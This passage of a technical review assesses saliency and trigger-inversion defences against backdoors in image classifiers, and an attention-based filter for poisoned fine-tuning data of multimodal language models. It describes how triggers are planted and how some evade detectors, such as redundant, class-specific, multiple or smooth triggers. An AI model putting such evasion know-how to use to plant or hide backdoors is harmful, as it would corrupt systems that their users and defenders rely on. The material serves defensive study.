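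The two methods that failed the randomisation test have the highest mean IoU in the table above, and Grad-CAM, which passed, has the lowest. Grad-CAM's coarse grid accounts for some of that gap, but guided backpropagation may also have benefited because the triggers were squares with sharp outlines. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) partly defends guided backpropagation, finding that the test's outcome depends on the task and that the method passed on images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label.

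The direct test is to show the same triggered images to a model without a backdoor and see whether the map still marks the trigger. The tables of Lin and colleagues include no such comparison, but *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) makes one for spurious signals, which are closely related to backdoors. A spurious signal is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with it, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. The researchers added a tag to all training images of one class and kept the models that moved more than 85% of other images to that class when they added the tag. This percentage is much like an attack success rate. They compared these models with normal ones, for which the figure was below 10%.

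The comparison used structural similarity, a score of visual likeness on which 1 means identical and two unrelated photographs get almost 0. They measured how closely each map resembled an ideal one that marks only the tag:

| Task and method | Model that relies on the tag | Normal model |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays, plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Hand X-rays, guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |
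| Dog breeds, plain gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dog breeds, guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps found the tag, but they also marked it in models that did not rely on it. The plain gradient has this problem too, although it passed the 2018 tests. For dog breeds, it marked the tag slightly better in the normal model than in the model that relied on it. A highlighted sticker is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor unless the defender also shows that the sticker changes the label.

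### Tests on medical images

Heatmaps of medical images are harder to interpret because an unexpected bright spot may be a real finding. In *Explainability Matters*, Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021) planted backdoors in a network that detects 14 diseases in chest X-rays. The triggers were black squares with areas of 1 to 16 pixels, and even a single pixel could produce a 100% attack success rate. Grad-CAM's heatmap centred on the lungs in a clean X-ray but moved towards the breastbone, where the trigger was, in the triggered copy.

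A map from a middle layer located the trigger more precisely than the map from the last layer. Nwadike and colleagues chose a middle layer whose feature maps have the same dimensions as the last layer's, so the gain didn't come from a finer grid. They suggest that earlier layers respond better to simple features like a few black pixels. But they show the effect on only one example X-ray and give no localisation score. They also didn't examine triggers placed where a radiologist would expect the model to look, and a careful attacker would probably choose such a location.

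Nikulins, Poļaka and Sudars (2026), in *Evaluating Binary, Perlin Noise, and Physical Mark Backdoor Attacks*, tested three kinds of trigger on ResNet-50 models. The first two are image-wide, so they can't be scored with a rectangle. The first raised every black background pixel of a brain scan from 0 to 1, a change nobody would see, and had an attack success rate of 100%. The second shifted the scan's pixels by small amounts in a smooth random pattern called Perlin noise, and succeeded on 96% of images. The third, doctors' pen marks in photographs of skin, also reached 96%.

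They scored the maps with deletion and insertion curves. For a deletion curve, the tester removes pixels from most to least salient, here 250 at a time, and plots the model's confidence in the target label. If the map highlights the trigger, confidence should drop early. An insertion curve starts from an empty image and adds the most salient pixels first, so confidence should rise early if the map is good. Unlike the recovering rate, neither curve requires the clean original.

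For the background trigger, the plain gradient clearly marked the background, while Guided Grad-CAM and a method that multiplies the gradient by pixel brightness highlighted other parts of the example scan. The multiplication method's failure is unsurprising, because it gives almost no weight to a trigger pixel with a brightness of 1. Even for the plain gradient, the deletion curve fell late. Nikulins and colleagues infer that the remaining background was enough to keep the backdoor active, so this trigger is redundant like the squares of 2020, but over a much larger area. For Perlin noise, the curves were too noisy to separate the trigger from the ordinary features it distorts.

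With the pen marks, all three methods highlighted the ink. The deletion curves are weaker support for this result than the researchers suggest, because deleted pixels were replaced with white and the model classified a completely white picture as malignant, the target label, with 100% confidence. The insertion curve therefore started at full confidence, before any of the photograph was added. Each set of curves also covers only 25 images, and the researchers chose the replacement colour or noise that gave the best results. They showed that the background trigger works on a vision transformer, a newer type of network, but ran the saliency analysis only on ResNet-50.

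### When the user does not know what to look for

All of these tests score a map against a trigger the tester already knows, but a defender has to look at the map and realise that something is wrong. Adebayo and colleagues studied this step in 2022 with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, in most cases with an explanation, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the classifier for use. The researchers warned only some of them about possible spurious signals.

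Without a warning, participants who saw no explanation gave the flawed model a median rating of 4, the same as the normal model. Those who saw saliency maps gave it a median of 3, so the maps made them somewhat more cautious but didn't lead them to reject it. With the warning, the median for saliency maps was still 3. The only group that rejected the flawed model, with a median of 2, had received the warning and used a different kind of tool, which measures how much a model relies on a concept the user names in advance.

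The researchers also compared maps of clean images from flawed and normal models, since a user who has never seen the tag can only inspect pictures without it. The guided backpropagation maps were fairly similar, with similarity scores of 0.64 to 0.75. Maps from the other methods differed more, with scores of 0.32 to 0.42. When the signal was a blurred background instead of a tag, the saliency methods performed poorly even on images that contained it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown signals. It also compares explanations from models with and without the signal. To make either comparison, someone who has downloaded a single model of unknown origin would first have to obtain a trustworthy counterpart.

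## How is a located region used to flag or clean an image?

A highlighted region may be a trigger or an ordinary feature such as a dog's head, so a defender needs a second test to distinguish them before rejecting the image or painting over the region. Many of these tests rely on the fact that a trigger works on almost any picture, whereas a dog's head pasted into a street scene seldom makes a model return "dog".

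### Pasting the region onto other images

Chou and colleagues built SentiNet on this difference in 2018. Because a Grad-CAM heatmap can cover both a trigger and a person's face, SentiNet first tries to identify what else the image shows. It cuts the image into segments that follow its edges and patterns and classifies each one separately. It then discards the label the model gave the whole image and keeps the most confident of the remaining labels, two in the case of ImageNet.

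SentiNet makes a Grad-CAM mask for the returned label and one for each proposed label, then subtracts each proposed label's mask from the returned label's mask. If the returned label's mask covers a patch and a face, and a proposed label's mask covers only the face, subtraction leaves the patch. SentiNet also keeps the unsubtracted mask as a candidate.

SentiNet next pastes each candidate region onto clean test images, 100 in the experiments, and counts how many the model now gives the suspect image's label. A large region can cause errors just by hiding the objects underneath, so SentiNet repeats the test with an inert pattern, normally random noise, in place of the region's content and records the model's average confidence.

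Suppose pasting a region onto 100 pictures changes the predicted label of 95 of them to the region's label, while pasting noise of the same shape leaves the average confidence at 0.9. The region's content must then be causing the change. If another region changes 60 pictures to its label, but noise of the same shape lowers the average confidence to 0.3, that region may just be covering too much of each picture.

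SentiNet plots every image by these two numbers and fits a curve to the outer edge of the clean images. It flags an image that lies beyond the curve by more than a margin. It estimates this margin from the clean images that fall outside the curve. The defender therefore needs clean images to set up the test, but no triggered ones.

On a face-recognition model, 368 of 400 triggered images received the target label. SentiNet detected 365 of those 368 (99.2%) and wrongly flagged one of the 400 clean images. It did much worse on the backdoored road-sign detector from *BadNets*, where it detected 114 of 134 successful attacks (85.0%) and wrongly flagged 19 of 145 clean images (13.1%). If 20 of 10,000 incoming images carried a trigger, as in the earlier example, those rates would give 17 correct alarms and about 1,300 false ones.

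Chou and colleagues think coarser heatmaps are the likely reason. Grad-CAM had a 12×12 grid in the road-sign detector and a 16×16 grid in the face model, so each cell in the detector's grid covered about 78% more of the image. The masks probably included parts of the sign unrelated to the trigger, which would disturb both measurements. Another possible cause is that every clean image in this test showed a stop sign, and a piece of the word "STOP" pasted onto a different sign might be enough to make the detector return "stop sign".

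An alarm from SentiNet doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor either. In an ImageNet model with no backdoor, SentiNet caught 98.5% of successful adversarial patches, which are stickers computed to fool a normal model. The paste test flags any small region that fools the model on many pictures, whether or not someone planted the weakness.

SentiNet is also slow. Chou and colleagues estimate a delay of 2.5 seconds per image, with 2 seconds for segmentation, 0.4 for Grad-CAM and 0.1 for classifying the pasted images. They expected the 0.1 seconds from a faster implementation. Their own software took about 2.5 seconds for that step, so the measured total is closer to 5 seconds.

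The paste test depends on a good mask, which a fixed Grad-CAM threshold can't guarantee. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense*, therefore use Grad-CAM only for a rough first guess. They draw a box around the pixels above 70% of the maximum, enlarge it, and search inside it for the smallest rectangle that behaves like a trigger. The search starts with 40 random rectangles, produces variants by combining them, and keeps the better of each old and new pair. Its score for a rectangle u is

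fitness(u) = 1000·flag + 1000·flips − s²/S

Here *flag* is 1 if covering the rectangle with the image's average colour changes the label, and 0 otherwise. The term *flips* is the share of ten clean images that take on the suspect label when the rectangle is pasted onto them. The rectangle's area is *s*, and the whole image's area is *S*.

The effect of the area penalty depends heavily on image size. One trigger in the experiments was a 2×2 block on a 32×32 road sign. A rectangle that fits it exactly loses 0.016 points, and an 8×8 rectangle around it loses only 4. The search would choose the larger rectangle if it converted just one more of the ten clean images, which earns 100 points. On a 224×224 image, a rectangle that fills a quarter of the picture loses 3,136 points, more than the 2,000 it can earn. The filter treats an image as clean if the best score is below zero, so it could find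 a trigger of that size only if a smaller piece of the trigger still worked.

After the search, the filter pastes the best rectangle onto clean images and classifies it as a trigger if the model's prediction for most of them changes to the suspect label. To repair the model, Zhou and colleagues paste the extracted triggers onto correctly labelled images and either retrain the network on the result or adjust only its batch normalisation layers, which rescale the signals between other layers.

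The extra precision takes a lot of computation. Each new rectangle requires 11 predictions, one for the covered image and ten for the pasted ones, so 40 rectangles per round for the maximum of 100 rounds take 44,000 predictions for a single image. The search ends early when the score stops improving, but even ten rounds take 4,400 predictions.

### Cutting the region out and repainting it

*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) cleans every incoming image instead of flagging suspicious ones, because a self-driving car that rejects a picture of a road sign still has to decide what to do at the sign. It computes a Grad-CAM map for the label the model predicted, cuts out the most salient region, fills in the hole and sends the result to the same backdoored model.

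The repainting matters because leaving a hole lowered accuracy by as much as 10%. Doan and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network to fill it. In such a network, a generator produces images and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Februus has two discriminators, one for the whole image and one for the repainted patch. The generator was trained on clean images with grey boxes of random size and position, since the defender doesn't know where a trigger will be. This training needs no labels.

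A sensitivity setting controls how much Februus removes. Doan and colleagues chose it separately for each task by removing as much as they could while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out clean images below 2%. The triggers were small objects such as a flower, a Post-it note, a flag on a shirt and a facial tattoo. The results were:

| Data | Attack success rate, before → after | Accuracy on clean images, before → after | Accuracy on triggered images, after |
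|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 100% → 0.25% | 90.79% → 90.18% | 90.08% |
| German road signs | 100% → 0.00% | 96.78% → 95.13% | 96.64% |
| Belgian road signs | 100% → 0.12% | 97.04% → 95.60% | 96.98% |
| Faces | 100% → 0.00% | 91.86% → 91.79% | 91.78% |

On road signs, Februus lowered the classifier's accuracy on clean images by about 1.5 points, while accuracy on cleaned triggered images was almost as high as it had been on clean images before the defence was applied. This is probably because Grad-CAM marks the trigger when there is one, so Februus removes the sticker and leaves the sign. On a clean image, the most salient region is part of the sign, which the generator then has to replace. Zhou and colleagues argue more generally that a defence which repaints every image will inevitably harm some clean ones, and point out that a single threshold can't suit triggers of every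 size.

Larger triggers mainly reduced accuracy, which began to fall once the trigger exceeded about 14% of the image. When a Post-it note covered a quarter of a German road sign, the attack success rate after cleaning was still only 1.93%, but the model labelled just 80.61% of the repainted signs correctly. A trigger in several pieces was less of a problem, with an attack success rate of 0.32% after cleaning.

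Februus did worst against a backdoor that works only on pictures from certain classes. Doan and colleagues planted one that was meant to respond to a trigger only in pictures of 50 of the 170 people. It succeeded on 97.95% of those people's pictures before cleaning and on 15.24% after. Removing more of each image would have lowered the success rate further, but would also have reduced accuracy.

The same backdoor would be a problem for a paste test. The trigger worked at most 17.7% of the time on people outside the chosen 50. If all 170 people have equally many pictures, pasting the trigger onto randomly selected faces would therefore change at most about 41% of the labels. Zhou and colleagues' filter would miss it because it requires a majority of labels to change.

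Doan and colleagues measured a delay of at most 29.86 milliseconds per image for Februus. They say this is about 800 times faster than SentiNet, which they list at 23.3 seconds. Chou and colleagues reported 2.5 seconds for SentiNet, their own method, which would make Februus about 80 times faster, a difference still large enough to matter in a car.

Both defences need access to the model's gradients. TRIM, a method from *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026), needs only the labels the model returns. It divides an image into regions with Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation model, and skips any region larger than a quarter of the image. It then repaints the others one at a time and has the model classify each version. If repainting a region changes the label, TRIM flags that region. Finally, it merges all flagged regions, repaints them together in the original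 image and returns the model's label for the result.

For low-resolution images, TRIM fills each hole from the neighbouring pixels. For larger ones, it uses the image generator Stable Diffusion. It also stores a numerical description of every region it has checked, so it can reuse the result when a similar region appears. After 1,000 images, 10% of regions in CIFAR-10 and 28% in ImageNet-10, a ten-class set of larger photographs, still needed repainting.

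TRIM has no paste test. If repainting a region changes the label, the region influenced the prediction, but it may not be a trigger. Repainting a fish's head in a clean photograph might change the label too. TRIM relies mainly on its size limit to avoid such mistakes, on the assumption that large regions are objects or background and small ones are more likely to be triggers.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy illustrate the method with a triggered stop sign that the model classified as "turn left". Repainting the letters S, T, O and P one at a time did not change the label, but repainting the trigger restored "stop". This shows that the method can find the trigger, but not that it would leave a clean sign alone, because the letters might determine the label when no trigger is present.

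The accuracy figures suggest that TRIM damages clean images. It lowered average clean accuracy from 91.9% to 85.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 81.6% to 76.8% on ImageNet-10, a larger loss than with Februus, though on different networks. It also lowered the average attack success rate from 97.9% to 3.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 78.5% to 5.1% on ImageNet-10. The 78.5% starting figure is misleadingly low because one of the five ImageNet-10 attacks worked only 10.5% of the time even without a defence. Without that attack, the average falls from 95.5% to 4.8%.

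Despite the paper's title, the main comparison uses 3×3-pixel triggers, even for the attack it lists as "blended", so it doesn't show how TRIM handles a pattern that covers a whole image. If that size is literal, the trigger takes up nine pixels of a 256×256 photograph. The smallest region TRIM kept in the paper's parameter tests had 32 pixels, so TRIM could have removed the trigger only as part of a larger region.

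In further experiments with more varied triggers, the attack success rate fell from 88.2% to 2.0% for a trigger distributed over several places, and from 98.1% to 16.3% for the input-aware attack, in which every image has its own pattern. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy explain that such patterns rarely match a stored description and are harder to isolate in one region. The false positive rate in these experiments was between 2.9% and 6.2%.

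The size limit means that TRIM never checks a region that fills more than a quarter of the image, even if it is the trigger. Changing the limit shows why Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy settled on this value:

| Largest region TRIM checks (share of image) | Attack success rate, CIFAR-10 | Attack success rate, ImageNet-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| 20% | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| 30% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
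| 50% | 4.8% | 6.2% |
| 100% | 8.5% | 10.6% |

Other settings affect TRIM more than the main results suggest. In a separate test with a 24×24 patch on part of ImageNet-10, raising the share of candidate regions that TRIM could repaint from 15% to 50% lowered clean accuracy from 78.5% to 38.2% and raised the attack success rate from 3.6% to 12.1%. Lowering the similarity required to reuse a stored verdict from 0.95 to 0.80 reduced clean accuracy from 73.1% to 24.9%, perhaps because TRIM then wrongly matched ordinary regions to earlier triggers. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the method is robust across a wide range of settings. TRIM is also intended for defenders without clean images, who would have no obvious way to tune it.

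Several triggers in one image can defeat the test because TRIM repaints each region separately. If two triggers have the same target label and either is enough to produce it, TRIM flags neither, just as an occluding square misses both halves of a redundant trigger. If the triggers have different target labels, removing the stronger one changes the label, which lets TRIM detect it, but the weaker one then determines the new label. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge that TRIM can miss a weaker trigger while a dominant one determines the label. They hope that stored verdicts will help with later images that contain the same pair. In their two-trigger experiment, the attack success rate still fell from 91.6% to 3.5%. They describe this as a result for that configuration, not a guarantee.

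Processing an ImageNet-10 image with Stable Diffusion takes about 7 seconds, so dropping the gradient gives no speed advantage over SentiNet. Simpler tools for segmentation and repainting take about 0.02 seconds each.

Xue, Qian and Xu published backdoor trigger segmentation, a method for localising diverse kinds of trigger, in *IEEE Transactions on Image Processing* in 2026. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy contrast TRIM with this method, arguing that it and other earlier approaches typically don't combine localisation with a check that the marked region causes the prediction. TRIM performs that check, but its evaluation has no IoU scores, so it doesn't show how closely the repainted regions match the triggers.

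### Triggers that don't occupy a region

If the trigger is a photo filter that tints the whole image, there is no separate region to cut out or paste. *MISA* (Kiourti, Li and colleagues, 2021) instead looks for an abnormal pattern of attributions, the scores that measure how much each feature contributed to the prediction. The features can be pixels or the outputs of any network layer. A trigger that covers the whole image might still depend on a few distinctive features in a later layer.

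MISA first uses DeepSHAP to compute attributions for the label the model returned. Like integrated gradients, DeepSHAP measures contributions against a baseline. A one-class support vector machine, which has learned the boundary of the attributions of clean images, then rejects any result that falls outside it.

If the classifier rejects the attributions, MISA takes the features whose scores are more than two standard deviations above the mean and inserts their values into 100 clean images at the same layer. It flags the suspect image if the predicted labels of at least half of the clean images change to the suspect image's label. MISA starts with the pixels and continues through the network until it flags the image or has no layers left to check.

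Kiourti and colleagues tested this on 409 backdoored models for small images of digits, clothing, everyday objects and road signs. The inner layers made a large difference:

| Trigger | Caught from pixels | Caught from inner layers |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 patch | 93.6% | 99.4% |
| 8×8 patch | 74.3% | 94.0% |
| Patch in the centre of the image | 68.1% | 89.1% |
| Scattered pixels | 67.8% | 97.6% |
| Noise over the whole image | 85.4% | 89.3% |
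| Instagram filter | 0.3% | 94.0% |
| Smooth trigger | 0.0% | 98.8% |

The smooth trigger, new at the time, was designed to escape frequency analysis by containing little high-frequency energy. MISA missed it every time when it used only pixels. When MISA detects the trigger from an inner layer, it finds a set of features that need not correspond to any place in the image, so a defender who wants to cover the trigger still doesn't know where to paint.

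MISA also raised more false alarms when it used the inner layers. On models without a backdoor, it flagged 14.7% of images from the inner layers, compared with 2.8% from the pixels. Features deep in a network represent whole objects more than edges or colours, so inserting a clean dog's strongest features into other images could well make the model classify them as dogs. A paste test may therefore be worse at telling an object from a trigger when it uses a deep layer.

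The abnormality classifier contributes less than the paper's emphasis on it suggests. Kiourti and colleagues made it so strict that it rejected about 70% of clean images, and inserting the features into other images removed most of these false alarms. On 23 road-sign models, leaving the classifier out raised the detection rate from 97.8% to 99.4% and the false positive rate from 12.7% to 19.1%. The classifier therefore prevents some false positives, but the method relies mainly on inserting the features, as SentiNet relies on pasting.

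MISA caught far more triggered images than STRIP, the overlay method from 2019, but also raised far more false alarms. On road signs with fixed triggers, MISA caught 99.3% of triggered images and wrongly flagged 18.7% of clean ones, while STRIP caught 26.2% and flagged almost no clean ones. The difference is partly due to where each method sets its threshold, but MISA also did better when Kiourti and colleagues varied both thresholds. MISA takes about 91 times as long as an ordinary prediction, or 93 to 290 milliseconds per image in their tests.

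Kiourti and colleagues also argue that Grad-CAM is too coarse to extract triggers. For one road-sign model with a square trigger, they extracted the trigger with Grad-CAM and then applied the insertion test. This caught 70.7% of triggered images with 4.3% false alarms, while MISA caught 100% with 1.2% false alarms. In an example image, they kept only the pixels with a Grad-CAM score above 0.8, their interpretation of Februus's setting. These pixels left out most of the trigger and included parts of the sign.

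That comparison covers only one model, and the competitor is a version of MISA that uses a Grad-CAM map, without SentiNet's mask subtraction or Februus's repainting. Februus reduced the attack success rate to zero on the same set of German road signs, though with a different trigger and network. The comparison does support the claim that a finer attribution map can improve a paste test, which fits Chou and colleagues' explanation for SentiNet's errors on the road-sign detector.

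### Filtering the data before training

A company that fine-tunes multimodal language models on data from its customers can look for triggers in the training set. *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* proposes a filter for this, Believe Your Eyes, which uses the model's attention weights. After fine-tuning on poisoned data, the model's attention in some layers shifts towards the trigger and away from the parts of the image that matter for the question. The paper calls this shift attention collapse.

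The filter measures it from the model's attention to each part of the image when it begins its answer. In LLaVA-v1.5, one of the models in the experiments, the image has 576 parts. If aₜ is the share of attention on part t, the entropy is

H = −Σₜ aₜ·ln aₜ

Attention spread evenly over all 576 parts gives an entropy of ln 576, about 6.36. If 90% of the attention is spread evenly over four parts that contain a trigger, and the rest evenly over the other 572, the entropy drops to about 2.21. The calculation doesn't use the location of those four parts, so the filter can identify a poisoned example without producing a mask. The attention map itself would show which parts received the most attention.

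Not every layer separates the two cases. For each layer, the filter fits two bell curves to the entropies of all the training examples and computes

separation = |μ₁ − μ₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the means of the curves and σ₁ and σ₂ their standard deviations. With means of 5 and 3 and standard deviations of 0.5, the separation is about 2.8. The filter keeps the layers above a threshold and averages each example's entropy over them. It then fits two curves again and discards the examples in the lower group. A second round of fine-tuning uses only the remaining data.

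The filter needs neither clean reference data nor labels identifying the poisoned examples, and the paper reports attack success rates near zero with little effect on normal performance. But the filter has no equivalent of the paste test. Questions about a small detail, such as the number on a bus, might also concentrate a model's attention, so a data set that mixes them with questions about whole scenes could produce two groups even if no one has poisoned it. The separation threshold offers some protection because it excludes layers where the groups overlap heavily. Mistakes also do less harm here than in a running system, because the company loses some training examples but no user gets a wrong answer or a rejected picture.

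The method also assumes that there are enough poisoned examples to form a separate group. An attack with very few, like the 50 images in 600,000 that Chen and colleagues used in 2017, might not produce a visible second curve. A patch should produce low entropy because it sits in a few parts of the image, but a pattern spread over all 576 parts has no single region for the model to focus on.

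## Can saliency find a backdoor when no triggered image is available?

SentiNet and the other image filters need an image that may contain a trigger. Someone checking a bought or downloaded model before use usually has only clean images. A saliency map of a clean image might still show that the model is unusually sensitive to the place where the trigger would go.

In a linear model, saliency would find the backdoor even without a triggered image. If white pixels in the bottom right corner raise the score of the target label, those pixels have large weights whether or not a particular image has a white corner. The gradient for that label is then large in the corner of every clean image.

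In a deep network, the gradient may not show this sensitivity, because a ReLU with a negative input blocks it. On a clean image, no gradient passes through neurons that respond only to the trigger, like those Gu and colleagues found. A clean image can therefore reveal a backdoor only if some neurons that respond to the trigger are also slightly active without it.

### Comparing the maps of all labels

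NeuronInspect, the 2019 detector by Huang and colleagues, computes a map for every label on a set of clean images and looks for a label whose maps differ from the rest. During the backward pass, it sets negative gradients to zero, much as guided backpropagation does. Huang and colleagues call the result rectified saliency. They describe the maps M of each label with three numbers:

sparseness = Σᵢⱼ |Mᵢⱼ|

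smoothness = Σᵢⱼ |(∇²M)ᵢⱼ|

persistence = Σᵢⱼ [T(M₁) ⊕ T(M₂) ⊕ … ⊕ T(M_k)]ᵢⱼ

Low values are suspicious for all three measures. The names are misleading, because a low "smoothness" value means the map is smooth.

Sparseness is the total heat in the map. Smoothness uses the Laplacian ∇², which compares each pixel with its neighbours and so penalises scattered heat. If nine pixels in a map have a value of 1 and the rest are zero, its sparseness is 9 however the pixels are arranged. Its smoothness is 24 if the nine pixels form a 3×3 square away from the border, but 72 if they are far apart.

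For persistence, T turns each map into a black-and-white mask, and ⊕ is the exclusive or. With two images, the formula counts the pixels that only one mask marks. The count is 0 if both masks mark the same 3×3 corner and 18 if they mark separate 3×3 squares. The idea is that the map for an ordinary label follows the contents of the picture, while the map for the target label keeps marking the same place. With more images, the formula counts pixels marked by an odd number of masks, which is harder to interpret, since three identical nine-pixel masks give 9 and four give 0.

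NeuronInspect adds the three numbers with weights of 0.1, 1 and 1 for handwritten digits and 1, 1 and 10 for road signs. For each label that scores below the median, it then divides the label's distance from the median by the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of all the labels' distances from the median. It first multiplies the MAD by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation. The result is the label's anomaly index. If the median is 50, the MAD is 4 and a label scores 30, its index is 20/(1.4826 × 4), or about 3.4. NeuronInspect flags any label with an index above 2.

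Huang and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training images in each experiment. In the digit models, triggers of 1×1 to 4×4 pixels gave the target label an index between 3.64 and 6.67, compared with a maximum of 1.77 in a clean model. For road signs, they trained 20 backdoored models with two trigger patterns, two positions and five sizes. NeuronInspect flagged only the target label in all 20.

Most of this success seems to come from persistence. In one road-sign test, the combined score gave the target label an index of 4.03. Sparseness alone gave 1.73 and smoothness alone 1.36, both too low to flag anything. Persistence alone gave 2.9 but also flagged two labels that weren't targets. The weights in the combined score therefore matter, and a buyer without a known backdoored model to test them on would find them hard to choose.

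### Searching for the pattern itself

Trigger inversion looks for a pattern that would work as a trigger. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang and colleagues treat each label y in turn as a possible target and search for the mask M and pattern Δ that minimise

ℓ(y, f((1 − M)·x + M·Δ)) + λ·Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ

over a set of clean images x. The first term is large when the model doesn't return y for the altered images, and the second is large when the mask is. The search adjusts λ so that more than 99% of the images receive the label. Sending every picture to an ordinary label should take a large alteration, but sending them to the target label takes no more than the attacker's trigger. *Neural Cleanse* therefore flags labels with abnormally small masks, again using an anomaly index above 2.

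A heatmap only shows where a model is sensitive in one picture, but a defender can paste a recovered pattern onto new pictures and count how often the model predicts the target label. In Wang and colleagues' six backdoored models, the recovered patterns succeeded at least 97.5% of the time. A high success rate doesn't indicate a backdoor by itself, because a search can find a pattern that works for any label even in a clean model, so defenders look for a pattern that is unusually small.

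All six infected models had an index above 3, and the clean ones stayed below 2. However, in a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, the method also flagged 23 uninfected labels, or 1.8%. If the scores of uninfected labels followed a bell curve, about 2.3% would fall far enough below the median to be flagged by chance. A fixed threshold of 2 is therefore risky for any model with many labels, whether the scores come from masks or heatmaps.

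For models backdoored as in *BadNets*, the search found patterns in the same place as the attacker's trigger, but not always of the same size. On road signs, the recovered mask had a total weight of 14.71, close to the true trigger's 16 pixels. On large face images, the mask had a total weight of 171, while the trigger had 576 pixels. Even if that mask lies entirely inside the trigger, its IoU with the trigger can't be much above 0.30.

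Assuming a small, fixed patch also limits what the search can recover. In *UNICORN*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023) ran *Neural Cleanse* on CIFAR-10 models with different triggers. The recovered patterns succeeded on 92.40% of images when the original trigger was a patch, but on only 61.90% when it was a warp. *UNICORN* also learns a transformation of the image and searches for the mask and pattern in the transformed version, which raised the success rate on the warp model to 99.95%. A mask in the transformed version need not correspond to any region of the original image, so the search may detect a trigger without locating it.

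### Which method finds more backdoors?

Huang and colleagues compared NeuronInspect with *Neural Cleanse* on their 20 road-sign models, four for each trigger size:

| Trigger size | NeuronInspect, anomaly index | NeuronInspect, target flagged | *Neural Cleanse*, anomaly index | *Neural Cleanse*, target flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×6 | 3.04–3.21 | 4 of 4 | 2.43–2.82 | 4 of 4 |
| 8×8 | 3.75–4.03 | 4 of 4 | 2.59–2.97 | 4 of 4 |
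| 10×10 | 3.79–4.02 | 4 of 4 | 2.11–2.88 | 4 of 4 |
| 12×12 | 3.67–3.80 | 4 of 4 | 1.77–2.44 | 1 of 4 |
| 14×14 | 3.54–3.66 | 4 of 4 | 1.42–1.89 | 0 of 4 |

*Neural Cleanse* fails on large triggers because the masks it reconstructs for them aren't unusually small. NeuronInspect doesn't have to reconstruct the trigger, so size matters less. It also flagged a model whose trigger was a pattern with 10% opacity over the whole image, with an index of 2.24, while *Neural Cleanse* reached only 1.44. NeuronInspect took 54 seconds to check the 43 road-sign labels, and *Neural Cleanse* took 557.

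An independent test in *TrojanZoo* (2020), a platform for comparing attacks and defences under the same conditions, gave the opposite result. The test used ten backdoored models for each of eight attacks. NeuronInspect's average index for the target label was between 0.41 and 1.28, so on average it missed all eight attacks. *Neural Cleanse* averaged above 2 for six of them, missing one attack that adds a separate module to the network and one that optimises the trigger and the model together.

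Several differences could explain the conflict. *TrojanZoo* used mainly CIFAR-10 photographs, which vary more than centred digits and road signs, so the maps of all labels may vary more too. Its triggers were 3×3 pixels, smaller than any in the road-sign comparison, and NeuronInspect's weights, tuned for digits and signs, may not suit photographs. The rectified map may be another weakness, because the method compares maps across labels and guided backpropagation may produce maps that hardly depend on the label. NeuronInspect's perfect score on road signs is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on other models.

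### What a recovered pattern does to the map

A buyer who has recovered a pattern can paste it onto clean images and make ordinary saliency maps of them. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, tried this with Grad-CAM on two road-sign classifiers, one normal and one backdoored with a small square as its trigger. They used the search from *Neural Cleanse* to recover a pattern for the target label, and it looked very similar to the attacker's square. They then made maps for the true label and the target label, with the original trigger, the recovered pattern, both or neither in the image.

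In the backdoored model, the saliency map for the target label highlighted the trigger, whether original or recovered. In the normal model, adding either pattern hardly changed the maps. However, Xu and colleagues judged the maps only by eye and gave no localisation score.

The backdoored model's map for the target label showed little response when the image had no trigger. We would expect this if the neurons that detect the trigger are inactive on clean images, and it suggests that Grad-CAM would be a poor basis for a detector like NeuronInspect. Once the buyer has a recovered pattern, the map adds little about location because the search has already supplied a mask, but it does show that the model responds to the recovered pattern much as it does to the original.

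The original trigger succeeded on 81.61% of images and the recovered one on 74.36%. The success rate was also 74.36% on images with both, perhaps because the recovered pattern covered the original. Xu and colleagues then removed the neurons with the strongest responses, which lowered the success rates to 48.42% and 40.87% and reduced clean accuracy by 1.7 points. Both patterns therefore seem to rely partly on the same neurons, but the backdoor still worked on many images after those neurons were removed.

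### Is there only one trigger to find?

*Neural Cleanse* found evidence that a backdoor can respond to more than one pattern. Wang and colleagues examined two face-recognition models whose triggers another team had designed to excite particular neurons. The recovered patterns were in different parts of the image from the original triggers and much smaller, with total weights of 311 and 574 against about 3,500 for each original. They still worked on more than 97.5% of images, and they activated the neurons most associated with the backdoor, though only about half as strongly as the originals.

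Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) studied such alternative triggers in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*. They backdoored ResNet-18 and VGG-19 networks with a patch, a blended picture, a warp or the input-aware attack, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. For each model, they separately averaged the internal features of clean images and of the same images with the trigger. They call the difference between the two averages the backdoor direction. They then optimised small changes to each clean image so that the model would return the target label and the image's features would move in this direction.

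When each pixel could change by up to an eighth of the brightness range, the alternative triggers worked on 92% to 100% of images for the CIFAR-10 models. The lowest rate overall was 63.44%, for the input-aware attack on TinyImageNet.

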